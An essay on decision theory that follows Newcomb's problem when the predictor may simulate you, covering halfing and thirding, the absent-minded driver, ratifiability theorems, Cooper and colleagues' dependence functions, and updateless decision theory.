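In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so you see whether the million is there before you choose. If you are sure that you are real, CDT and EDT both imply that you should take both boxes, because your choice can't be evidence about something you already see. But if Omega predicts by simulation, it has to show the simulated person boxes too, and you might be that person.

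Suppose Omega always runs two simulations, one with the million in view and one without, before it sets up the real boxes. There are then always three copies of you, two of them simulated, so before you look at the boxes, self-sampling and self-indication both give a probability of 2/3 that you are simulated.

Omega could save time by tossing a coin to decide which of these scenes to simulate first. If the simulated person takes one box on seeing the million, or both on seeing none, the choice fits the scene, and Omega sets up the real boxes in the same way. Otherwise it simulates the other scene too. If you always take one box, Omega needs one simulation when it starts with the full box and two when it starts with the empty box. Counting the real you, there are two copies in the first case and three in the second. Under self-indication, these five positions are equally likely, and three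 of them are simulated, so the probability of being simulated is 3/5. Self-sampling gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, which is less than two percentage points lower.

Even this small difference disappears when you look inside the box. If you see the million, you are either the real person or the one simulated person who also sees it, so both assumptions give 1/2. If taking both boxes in the simulation would cost the real person the million, CDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, even though you can see the million. If the box is empty and you are sure you always take one box, you can conclude that you are simulated, because Omega never gives a real one-boxer an empty box.

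When Omega saves time in this way, the number of simulations depends partly on how you choose. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post, gives an extreme example. You sit at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If you press "sim", the computer creates a thousand copies of you who face what looks like the same choice. The original gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for pressing "not sim", while a copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Everyone cares only about their own money.

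Pressing "sim" pays you a dollar more whether you are the original or a copy. But if you press it, you should think you are almost certainly a copy and expect about $2.01. If you press "not sim", there are no copies, so you must be the original and will get $9. EDT therefore recommends "not sim" and CDT recommends "sim". One commenter defended "sim" by comparing it to erasing the evidence for global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making it any less likely. Pressing "sim" likewise lowers your expected payoff only by making you unsure who you are, and it doesn't leave you any worse off. The comparison seems fair, since an original who presses "not sim" gives up a dollar just to be sure who they are. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Omega runs its simulation whatever you choose, so you can settle on a value of p before you decide.

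### If you don't know Omega's method

Critics point out that Newcomb's problem specifies how often Omega is right but not how it makes its predictions. The probability of being the simulation depends on whether Omega simulates anyone, and how many times, so you seem to need facts that the problem doesn't include. Neal avoids part of the difficulty by assuming that you know Omega's method, or have inferred it from accuracy you can't otherwise explain. He doesn't consider what you should do if you only suspect that Omega uses simulations.

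The objection is serious for halfers. Suppose the predictor who is right three times in four runs a second simulation after tails and ignores the result. Omega's predictions don't change, but a halfer now has to divide the 1/2 for tails among three copies instead of two, so each gets 1/6. Only one of them can affect the box, so under CDT one-boxing is worth M/6 − 2K/3 more than two-boxing, and the threshold for M/K rises from 3 to 4. If Omega instead runs the ignored simulation after heads, there are two copies in either case, each with probability 1/4, and the threshold falls to 2. With prizes of $2,500 and $1,000, the halfer would then switch from two boxes to one because of a simulation whose result Omega ignores.

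The same calculation for the other combinations gives these thresholds:

| How you decide | No ignored simulation | Ignored simulation after tails | Ignored simulation after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| CDT with thirding | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EDT with halfing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EDT with thirding | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 |

A thirder who follows CDT also changes the probability of being simulated, from 1/3 to 1/2 in both of the new cases. The threshold stays the same because the ignored simulation reduces the weight of the costs and benefits of one-boxing in equal proportion. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that CDT with thirding allows the same policies in every simulation model of a given predictor. Any predictor that you can model with simulations has infinitely many such models, since you can always add a simulation that Omega ignores.

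This also makes the rumor about a trillion simulations less alarming. If Omega runs n simulations and picks one at random to consult, you are simulated with probability n/(n + 1), but your choice then has only a 1/n chance of determining what goes into the box. One-boxing is therefore worth (M − K)/(n + 1) more than two-boxing in expectation. A larger n shrinks this advantage, but it stays positive as long as M is more than K. A thirder who believes the rumor may be badly wrong about how many simulations Omega runs, but will still be right to take one box.

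The theorem doesn't help if you doubt that Omega simulates people at all and, like Neal, refuse to treat a statistical prediction as a possible position of your own. You then need to estimate how likely Omega is to use a simulation. The formulas for q still work if q is your degree of belief instead of the chance of a coin. They also apply to doubts about whether a simulation would be conscious. A halfer splits a 1% chance of consciousness evenly between the two positions, which gave the p of 0.5%, while a thirder would get 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. At the usual prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing to a thirder who thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that Omega is running a conscious simulation, and to a halfer who thinks there are more than about two in a thousand.

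## Check the choice against the best policy chosen in advance

With prizes of $2,500 and $1,000 and a predictor who was right three times in four, CDT with thirding did as well as the best policy, while CDT with halfing did worse. A theorem that two economists proved in 1997 explains this. When several copies of an agent act on the same policy, CDT with thirding never has a reason to switch away from the best policy. But it may also have no reason to switch away from a bad one, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to a predictor who runs no copies.

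### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied people who make decisions after forgetting what they did earlier. In their best-known example, you are driving home at night on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If you miss both, you sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when you reach one, you can't remember whether you have already passed the other.

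This problem resembles one with an Omega that simulates you, although it has no predictor. Your decision function may run twice, you can't tell which run you are in, and the first run determines whether the second happens.

You can't plan to leave only at the second exit, because you won't recognize it. If you always leave, you end up in the dangerous area, and if you always continue, you get the motel. You can do better by randomizing. Let p now be the probability that you continue at any exit you reach. You get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

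4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that you may want to change your plan on the road. Suppose you can't randomize and have planned to continue. When you reach an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. You have learned nothing unexpected and your preferences haven't changed, yet you now want to leave. But if you would also have left at the first exit, this must be the first exit and you should continue, so the reasoning is circular.

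Randomizing doesn't obviously help. Suppose your policy is p = 2/3 and you are a thirder. You always reach the first exit, and you reach the second two times in three, so the expected numbers of visits are 1 and 2/3. This gives you a probability of 3/5 of being at the first exit and 2/5 of being at the second. If you keep these probabilities and choose a new p for this exit and any later one, you will want to maximize

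3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would get only 1 on average. A driver who kept revising p and recalculating the probabilities would settle at p = 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning a drive and acting during it do involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The calculation that gave 1/3 assumes that you can reset your choice at a later exit as well as at this one. In fact you only decide what to do here. If you take it as given that you continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the two acts are worth:

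- Leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The 2 in the second line is your expected payoff if you are at the first exit and drive on, since you then get home one time in three and reach the motel otherwise. The two acts are equally good, so you have no reason to abandon the policy of continuing two times in three. Both are worth more than 4/3 because a thirder gives extra weight to drives that reach the second exit, which never end in the dangerous area.

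Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explained in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to critics, that they had wanted to point out problems with the model economists commonly use for such decisions. Those problems remain, because the model doesn't specify whether a driver at an exit is choosing one act or a new plan.

### Why the best policy passes the test

A policy is *ratifiable* if, under CDT, you have no reason to depart from it at any point when you expect to follow it at every other point. Continuing with probability 2/3 is ratifiable for a thirder. More generally, Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if every call is a call of the same policy, any ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

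You can see why from the effect of a very small increase in p. Such an increase changes what you do at both exits. To find its effect on your expected payoff, take each exit, multiply the advantage of continuing there by the expected number of times you reach it, and add the results:

- First exit: 1 × (4 − 3p)
- Second exit: p × (1 − 4) = −3p

The total is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the curve 4p − 3p². A thirder who follows CDT does the same sum, but divides the expected numbers of visits by their total to get probabilities. The thirder therefore prefers continuing when the curve slopes up and leaving when it slopes down. At the top, the slope is zero, so neither act is better.

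Halfing uses different weights. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, one drive in three ends at the first exit. A halfer gives probability 1/3 to being on such a drive and splits the other 2/3 equally between the two exits of a longer drive, so the first exit gets 2/3 in total. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so a halfer who follows CDT abandons the best policy. This driver has no reason to change once the probability of continuing is about 0.74, which is worth about 1.32 instead of the best policy's 1.33.

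The theorem applies to Newcomb's problem when Omega runs one accurate simulation. One-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever the other copy does, so always one-boxing is the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

### Which rules go with which theories

EDT with halfing also finds the best policy for the driver. If you treat your choice of p as evidence that you use the same p at both exits, and give each possible drive its original probability, you maximize 4p − 3p², as you did before setting off. *Putting a Value on Beauty* (Briggs, 2010) shows that both pairings, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing, agree with the best policy in a class of such problems. In 2016 Jessica Taylor gave a proof for CDT with thirding that covers agents who have no memory and act only on what they currently see.

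EDT with halfing is less reliable when copies see different things. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats EDT with a form of double halving as an alternative to ex ante optimality, and the two can lead to different choices. Suppose you wake once in a red room and once in a blue one, with no memory of the other waking. You win $3 if you press a button both times, $2 if you never press it, and nothing if you press it once. If you expect never to press, and your choice in the red room is no evidence of your choice in the blue one, you won't press in either room, and you'll win $2 when you could have won $3.

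EDT can avoid this by treating your choice in one room as evidence about your choice in the other. But *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that reasoning this way can expose an agent to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though the agent finds each one attractive or fair.

A variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem shows how this can happen. After heads, Beauty wakes once, in a red or blue room chosen at random. After tails, she wakes twice, once in each color. Every time she wakes, she can pay £0.75 for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she sees red. Even if she is a halfer who counts only wakings that look like this one, she now gives tails a probability of 2/3, because she was certain to see red after tails but had only an even chance of it after heads. She also thinks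 that if she buys now, she buys in the blue room too. EDT therefore values buying at

2/3 × 2 × £0.25 − 1/3 × £0.75 ≈ £0.08

so she buys. On Sunday, however, she would have expected this policy to lose money, since it gains £0.50 after tails and loses £0.75 after heads. A bookmaker who also sells her a fair bet on Sunday, which wins £0.625 on heads and loses £0.625 on tails, can be sure that she ends up £0.125 poorer.

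She has counted the second waking twice, just as an agent using EDT with thirding counted the second copy twice in Newcomb's problem. If she used CDT with thirding instead, she would value the coupon at 2/3 × £0.25 − 1/3 × £0.75, or about −£0.08, and correctly refuse it.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

Passing the test is a weak achievement, and Neal's version with three simulations shows how weak. Omega follows the majority, everyone randomizes separately, and p is now each one's probability of one-boxing. The probability that the box is full is

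q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person expects to win $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). The slope of this is 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000. It is zero at the best policy, p = 0.999833, which is worth $1,000,000.08.

The eight cents come from everyone taking both boxes once in 6,000 times. The real person gains an average of about 17 cents from the transparent box. Omega leaves the opaque box empty only if two simulations take both boxes on the same occasion, which loses the real person about 8 cents on average.

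From the inside, you have a probability of 3/4 of being one of the simulations. Even then, your choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Neal calculates the advantage of one-boxing as

−1/4 × $1,000 + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

At p = 0.999833 this is zero, as Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem requires. At p = 1 it is −$250, because the other simulations all take one box and your vote can't change the result, so under CDT you should take both boxes.

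Neal doesn't discuss p = 0, but his formula gives −$250 there too. If everyone else always takes both boxes, one vote for one-boxing won't fill the box either, so universal two-boxing is ratifiable. The formula is also zero at p = 0.000167:

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected winnings | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | Yes |
| 0.000167 | $999.92 | Yes |
| 0.999833 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
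| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | No |

The test passes a policy worth a thousand dollars but not one worth a million. Even the worst policy passes, because the test requires only a slope of zero, and the slope is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top.

These policies aren't equally stable. Neal points out that if you drift slightly from 0.999833, the formula moves you back toward it, but if you drift from 0.000167, it moves you further away. You get stuck at two-boxing only if you expect each copy to take one box less than about once in 6,000 times, so even slight doubts about the other copies would move a two-boxer away from that policy.

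In other problems it is easier to get stuck on a worse policy. Suppose the driver's first exit is worth 2, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 3. The best policy is always to continue. But if you expect always to leave, any exit you reach must be the first, and if you continued you would leave at the second and get nothing, so you leave now. CDT with thirding recommends continuing only if you already expect to continue more than a third of the time. To do better you would have to change your choice at both exits, but your present act controls only one of them.

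The nested simulations of Kovarik and colleagues have the same feature. The researchers prove that these simulations make a single game equivalent to an endlessly repeated one, including from the point of view of an agent who doesn't know which level it is on. Two agents can then sustain cooperation by threatening to betray anyone who has betrayed them in a simulation. But one agent can use the same threat to make the other accept being betrayed whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

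### Predictors that run no copies

So far, every call has been to your own policy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still reach the best policy if the predictor, or another person, resembles you only to some degree. They call anything whose behavior depends on your policy a *dependant*, and describe the connection with a *dependence function*, F. If you one-box with probability p, the dependant does so with probability F(p). F(p) is p for an accurate simulation and 1/4 + p/2 for the predictor who is right three times in four.

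F describes what you should expect the dependant to do given your policy, whatever the reason for the connection, so "depends" doesn't imply causation here.

If you could replace the dependant with a number of simulations of you and a rule for combining their answers, you could apply Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem to the result. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when F is a polynomial with no negative coefficients. With two possible acts, this means you can write both F(p) and 1 − F(p) as sums of products of p and 1 − p, without subtracting anything. For example, the majority rule gives 3p² − 2p³, which you can rewrite without the minus sign as p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Each product is the probability of some pattern of answers from the simulations, and its coefficient comes from how often the rule fills the box after that pattern, so a negative coefficient would require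 a negative probability.

The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this condition. It describes an Omega who never fills the box for people who always make the same choice, and always fills it for people who toss a fair coin. Suppose this Omega ran N simulations. It would have to leave the box empty whenever all N took both boxes, because that is what always happens when p = 0. But if you toss a fair coin, all N simulations will take both boxes with probability (1/2)^N, so Omega would sometimes leave the box empty for you too. With 20 simulations this would happen about one time in a million. A finite number of simulations can come very close to this F but can't match it.

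### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues illustrate their method with a version of the prisoners' dilemma. The police have caught the twins Dorothea and Theodora robbing a bank, and each must decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or testify against her sister (defect). Theodora decides twice, because she takes a drug that makes her forget the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her payoffs are:

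| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that her sister reasons as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The probability that Theodora cooperates rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when Dorothea always cooperates. The probability would be the same if Theodora, each time she woke, ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora wakes twice, so she would run six simulated Dorotheas, and there is one real one. A thirder in Dorothea's position would therefore assign a probability of 6/7 to being simulated.

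If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is simulated, her vote matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion disagree, and it helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion. Cooperating is then worth 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) on average. The overall advantage of cooperating is

6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero at about p = 0.36 and p = 0.88. At p = 0 and p = 1 it is −2/7.

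To find the best policy, we need Dorothea's expected payoff before anyone decides. Her own cooperation always costs her 2 and her sister's always gains her 3, so the payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3 × F(p)². The square is there because Theodora has to cooperate twice. (One formula in the main text of the paper leaves it out, but the appendix includes it.)

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Ratifiable? |
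|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and a CDT agent following it has no reason to change. As in Neal's example, the worst policy is also ratifiable. Always cooperating and always defecting are worth the same, but only always defecting is ratifiable.

### Dependence that simulations can't reproduce

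In a second version, Dorothea also takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on *both* occasions with this probability, so the probability on each occasion is its square root. Since a square root isn't a polynomial, no finite number of simulations can reproduce it. The best policy is still easy to find, because Dorothea's expected payoff is 2 + (3 − 2)(0.8p + 0.1), which is highest when she always intends to cooperate.

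Cooper and colleagues first approximate the dependence with more and more simulations. Theodora could run N simulations, count how often they cooperate, and apply the square-root formula to that frequency. They prove that this works for any continuous F, and that the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the real one. The result is of limited help because an approximation can stay close to F and still have many tiny ripples. Each ripple can add new points where the slope is zero, and therefore new ratifiable policies, so a suitably odd series of approximations can make nearly any policy look acceptable.

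They then propose a rule that needs no simulations, called *Generalised Generalised Thirding*. It requires F to be differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere. Suppose you shift your policy a small fraction, e, of the way toward some act. The rule describes the dependant's response with a weight, ρ, and a target policy, τ, for that act:

new F = old F + e × ρ × (τ − old F)

apart from terms that become negligible as e shrinks. The weight says how fast the dependant moves, and the target says where it is heading. Your probability of being the dependant at some point is then proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times that point occurs. If you are there and take the act, you suppose that the dependant follows τ. For an accurate simulation you can set ρ to 1 and let τ be the act itself, which gives ordinary thirding. If your policy tells you nothing about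 the dependant, you can set ρ to 0 and be sure that you are somebody else.

For the second Dorothea, one permissible choice of weights is 0.8 for herself and 2 for each of Theodora's two decisions. These weights give her a probability of 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora. Cooperating loses 2 if she is herself and gains 0.6 if she is Theodora. Its overall advantage is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she has no reason to stop cooperating.

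Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is differentiable, CDT allows a policy under this rule exactly when the expected payoff doesn't slope upward from it in any direction. The best policy always meets this condition, but so do the bad policies described earlier, including those at the bottom of the expected payoff curve.

### When no reasonable belief will do

If F can jump, the method fails, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable replacement exists. They call a theory of self-locating belief *faithful* if it always assigns some probability to your being any exact copy of you that might exist, and treats your taking an act as making that copy more likely to take it. They call a theory *fanciful* if it ever assigns positive probability to your being in a situation that can't occur under your policy. A reasonable theory should be faithful and not fanciful, but they describe a problem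 in which the only ex ante optimal policy isn't ratifiable under any such theory.

You have a bottle of wine, which a predictor poisoned yesterday if there was any chance, however small, that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow that policy and you are the real drinker, the wine must be safe, because the predictor never poisons it under that policy. Under a theory that isn't fanciful, you can't take the possibility of poison into account, so drinking would gain you 1. If you are somehow the predictor, your choice makes no difference, since nobody is going to drink the wine. CDT therefore tells you to drink, contrary to the best policy.

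The jump comes from the predictor's ability to detect any probability of drinking above zero. To do this, the predictor has to read the probability directly from your program, because watching simulations isn't enough. If it only ran 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine when you drank in at least one, the best policy would be to drink about one time in 200,000, and CDT with thirding would have no reason to deviate from it.

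You could try to save the method by giving up one of the two conditions. Cooper and colleagues show that if a theory accepts the best policy in every problem, even those with jumps, there are problems in which the dependant is almost a perfect copy of you and every randomized policy passes. In those problems, the test can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

A second limit is that the theorems assume you and your copies randomize independently, which may not be true of agents that are computer programs. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. Omega simulates you and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins, you should always take a random box, for an average profit of $0.50. But if Omega also copies your random number generator, you will always pick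 the same box as the simulation and lose $1, so the best policy is to take neither. That policy isn't ratifiable, because if you expect the simulation to take neither box, taking one yourself has an expected profit of $0.50.

### Whether these are really beliefs

It seems backward to decide where you are by asking which answer would make you rich. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they want beliefs that "justify good policies". Whether they have found any depends on what you require of a belief.

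Conitzer examines this way of arguing in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("de se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself). You turn a problem such as Sleeping Beauty into a decision, work out what each candidate belief would lead you to do, and judge whether that action is reasonable. One difficulty is that a bad choice may come from the decision theory instead of the belief. Halfing leads the driver astray with CDT but not with EDT, so the driver's losses are evidence against combining halfing with CDT, but they can't show which of the two is wrong.

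Thirding doesn't depend on this kind of argument when the copies are real. Elga argued for it without mentioning payoffs, and the driver's probability of 3/5 is the share of visits that are to the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem shows that a belief with independent support also leads to good choices. This order of explanation seems right to me, and it applies when Omega simulates you in full.

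Dorothea's beliefs are harder to defend. She knows that she isn't Theodora, who is in another cell and has taken a different drug. A probability of 5/6 that she is Theodora would affect what she expects to see in a mirror or hear when a guard calls her name, but nobody thinks it should. The probability also depends on how the situation is modeled. When Cooper and colleagues model the same situation by matching F with simulations only near Dorothea's chosen policy, she gets 2/3 instead of 5/6. Both probabilities support cooperation, and she has no evidence that could favor one over the other.

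Cooper and colleagues rule out the crudest kind of wishful thinking by requiring that your beliefs depend only on the structure of the problem and on your policy, not on the payoffs. Dorothea can't raise her probability of being Theodora just because she would like a shorter sentence, and the same probabilities have to work if the payoffs change. This condition makes the probabilities a consistent method of calculation, but I don't think it makes them beliefs about where she is.

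A follower of CDT could also reject the standard. The "best policy" is the one with the highest expected payoff *conditional* on your having it, which is how EDT evaluates policies. Suppose Omega predicts your choice from your DNA. If you choose a policy as an adult, your choice can't change your DNA, so CDT recommends adopting two-boxing, even in advance. CDT recommends adopting one-boxing only when the policy is chosen early enough to influence the prediction. But if Omega is going to simulate you tomorrow, your policy today influences what the simulation will do, so both theories recommend adopting one-boxing.

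An agent who knows F and the payoffs can find the best policy without any of these probabilities. They become useful later, when the agent is in front of the boxes and might be tempted to deviate, because it can use them to check that CDT gives it no reason to. But if CDT also gives no reason to deviate from a bad policy, an agent following that policy can't use the probabilities to get out of it, since that would require choosing for all the calls at once.

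## Treat the simulation's answer as part of your own output

A follower of CDT can get stuck on a bad policy because each act settles only one call of the decision function. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, you choose what the function returns and weigh the consequences everywhere it runs. The same choice settles what both the simulation and the real person do, so you don't need a probability of being the simulation. UDT does require knowing which processes run your function and what would happen if it returned something it doesn't actually return.

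### Newcomb's problem as a world program

Call your decision function S, and suppose that it is pure. If Omega's simulation is accurate, we can rewrite the earlier two-call program as a single function that returns your winnings:

```
def world():
    # Omega fills the opaque box.
    if S("boxes") == "one box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    # You choose in front of the real boxes.
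    if S("boxes") == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The program returns $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "two boxes". It can't return the other two amounts in the original payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, because that would require S to give two different answers to the same input.

We got $1,001,000 earlier by changing your act but not the simulation's answer. CDT evaluates your act as if you could make that change, whereas UDT doesn't include it among your options. Garrabrant used Newcomb's problem to argue that even pure functions have side effects, but in this program one-boxing is $999,000 better because S is pure.

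### UDT 1.0

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks you to imagine that you are an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data. You must return an output, Y. To choose it, you consider what would follow if S returned each possible Y on input X. You can't find the right Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

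Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and Dai calls what happens next in that program the *computational consequences* of Y. If a program instead calls a different subroutine that always returns the same value as S, your choice has *logical consequences* for that program too. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

You then choose the Y that maximizes

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

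where E is a possible history of how all these programs run, U(E) is how much you value that history, and P_Y(E) is its probability if S returns Y on X. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies these probabilities. Dai left open how it would work.

Omega's call to S uses the same code and input as yours, so if you suppose that S returns "one box" on this input, you are also supposing that Omega receives "one box". This is why *Functional Side Effects* calls your choices in simulations "direct results" of the function's output.

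U also applies to whole histories, not just to the values that programs return. Suppose Omega 1 tortures a simulation of you and Omega 2 treats it well. Both return 0, but their histories differ, so an agent that follows UDT can prefer Omega 2 even though the torture is not part of what S returns.

You still need ordinary probabilities about the world, such as the chance that a predictor who is right three times in four runs a simulation at all. But you don't have to choose between thirding and halfing to work out that, judged in advance, one-boxing is the best policy when the large prize is more than twice the small one. If the predictor ignores the simulation's answer, running the simulation makes no difference to which policy is best.

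UDT is "updateless" because it doesn't discard possibilities that an observation has ruled out. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, an AI starts with $100, Omega asks for the $100 after heads, and the reward after tails for an AI that would have paid is $10,000. With an accurate prediction, the two policies are worth:

- Paying: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

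The AI therefore pays after seeing heads. The simulation-aware follower of CDT also paid, but only because it might have been the simulation. An AI that follows UDT pays even if it is certain that it is real and that the coin landed heads.

Dai's formula doesn't remove the difficulty about selfish simulations, though. If a person wants the money for "me", their preference depends on which run is theirs. A value assigned to whole histories can't represent that preference unless it also marks one of the runs as "mine".

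### Two numbered copies

Dai soon found a problem that UDT 1.0 may get wrong. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given each copy a different number. Yours is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise both get nothing.

The inputs now differ, so returning A on input 1 doesn't by itself settle what S returns on input 2. Suppose you conclude that if S(1) is A, then S(2) is also A. By symmetry, if S(1) is B, then S(2) is B, and you get nothing either way. If you instead conclude that S(2) will be the opposite of S(1), both letters look equally good, so you might as well return A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so you both get nothing.

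UDT 1.0 would succeed if its mathematical intuition favored A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. But nothing in Dai's description explains why it would, and choosing the intuition that gives the answer we want would be cheating.

UDT 1.1 has you set the number aside and choose a whole function from inputs to outputs. There are four:

| S(1) | S(2) | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
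| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. You calculate the expected utility of implementing each function f and pick the best one, f*, before looking at your input X. You then look at X and return f*(X). In this problem two functions tie for best, so the copies need the same tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the function that comes first alphabetically. Since they run the same program and haven't yet used their numbers, they break the tie alike. Copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. The same method wins $3 in the earlier problem with the red and blue rooms, where an agent that chose separately in each room could get only $2.

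### Control or side effect

*Functional Side Effects* rejects this repair. Garrabrant prefers UDT 1.0 and thinks copy 1 went wrong by considering only its output. Copy 1 should try to return one letter in a way that has the side effect of making copy 2 return the other. To do this, it could search for a function with that side effect, and it might end up running UDT 1.1. But Garrabrant doesn't want UDT 1.1 as the general rule, because copy 1 then acts as if it had complete control over copy 2.

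A commenter answered that UDT 1.1 doesn't assume such control. Under UDT 1.1, an agent considers what will happen throughout the world if it implements a given function, including whatever Garrabrant calls side effects. It seemed "just a matter of language" to the commenter whether copy 1 "controls" copy 2's choice or the choice is a "side effect".

The commenter seems right about this problem, and Garrabrant's two definitions of a side effect show why. Copy 2's letter is a side effect of copy 1's call if a side effect is anything beyond the single value the call returns. It isn't one if a side effect is anything beyond the function's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, because the letter is part of that mapping. UDT 1.0 chooses a value, while UDT 1.1 chooses a mapping. This difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because the two calls have the same input.

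The choice between them matters more when the copies want different things. Suppose copy 1 dies if the letters match, and copy 2 dies if they differ. Garrabrant would choose at random, so that the other copy couldn't take advantage of him. UDT 1.1 gives little help, because each of the four functions kills exactly one copy. Before you look at your number, you have no reason to prefer any of them, but once you've seen it, you and the other copy each want to be the one that survives.

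The commenter thought this was all the more reason to choose before looking. If seeing the number will change your preferences, your later self may work against what you want now. He and Garrabrant eventually agreed that the "input" should mean only information you haven't yet received or processed. Anything you already know is part of your source code and may affect your probabilities and values. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle what to do once you know your number. Garrabrant pointed out that in the original story, you learn the number before you learn what the experiment is. Dai suspected that reasoning about correlated choices might never be enough to secure a fair outcome among agents with different programs and preferences.

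### UDT2 and the time it takes to decide

Dai commented under *Functional Side Effects* that Garrabrant's proposal seemed very similar to an earlier idea, UDT2. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to turn into and when, instead of an output or a mapping.

Dai devised it for a prisoners' dilemma between two UDT agents, one of which has far more computing time. While working out the consequences of its options, the faster agent may accidentally simulate the slower one and learn what it will do, and the faster agent then has no reason to cooperate. Dai suggested that both agents should first rewrite themselves as a program, K, that simulates the original pair and cooperates only if both turned themselves into K within a time limit. In the problem of the numbered copies, both copies would rewrite themselves as the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B".

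One of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem shows why the timing matters. Omega simulates you for 10^100 steps and fills the box only if the simulation has answered "one box" by then. You have 10^200 steps for the real decision. If the simulation needs more than 10^100 steps to answer, the box is empty, even if the answer would eventually have been "one box".

This case supports Garrabrant's general doubt about the input-output model better than the ordinary Newcomb's problem does. Two functions can return the same value for every input, yet your winnings can differ by a million dollars because one function is slower.

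Another commenter asked why UDT2 wasn't just UDT 1.0 with a restricted set of outputs, each of the form "turn into program T at time t". Dai never stated UDT2 precisely, and later said he wasn't very happy with it.

### One choice for the act and the prediction

In related theories, you also choose something that determines the output of both calls. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (2010), you choose as if you were determining the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out. You still update on what you observe, so in counterfactual mugging you keep the $100 after seeing heads.

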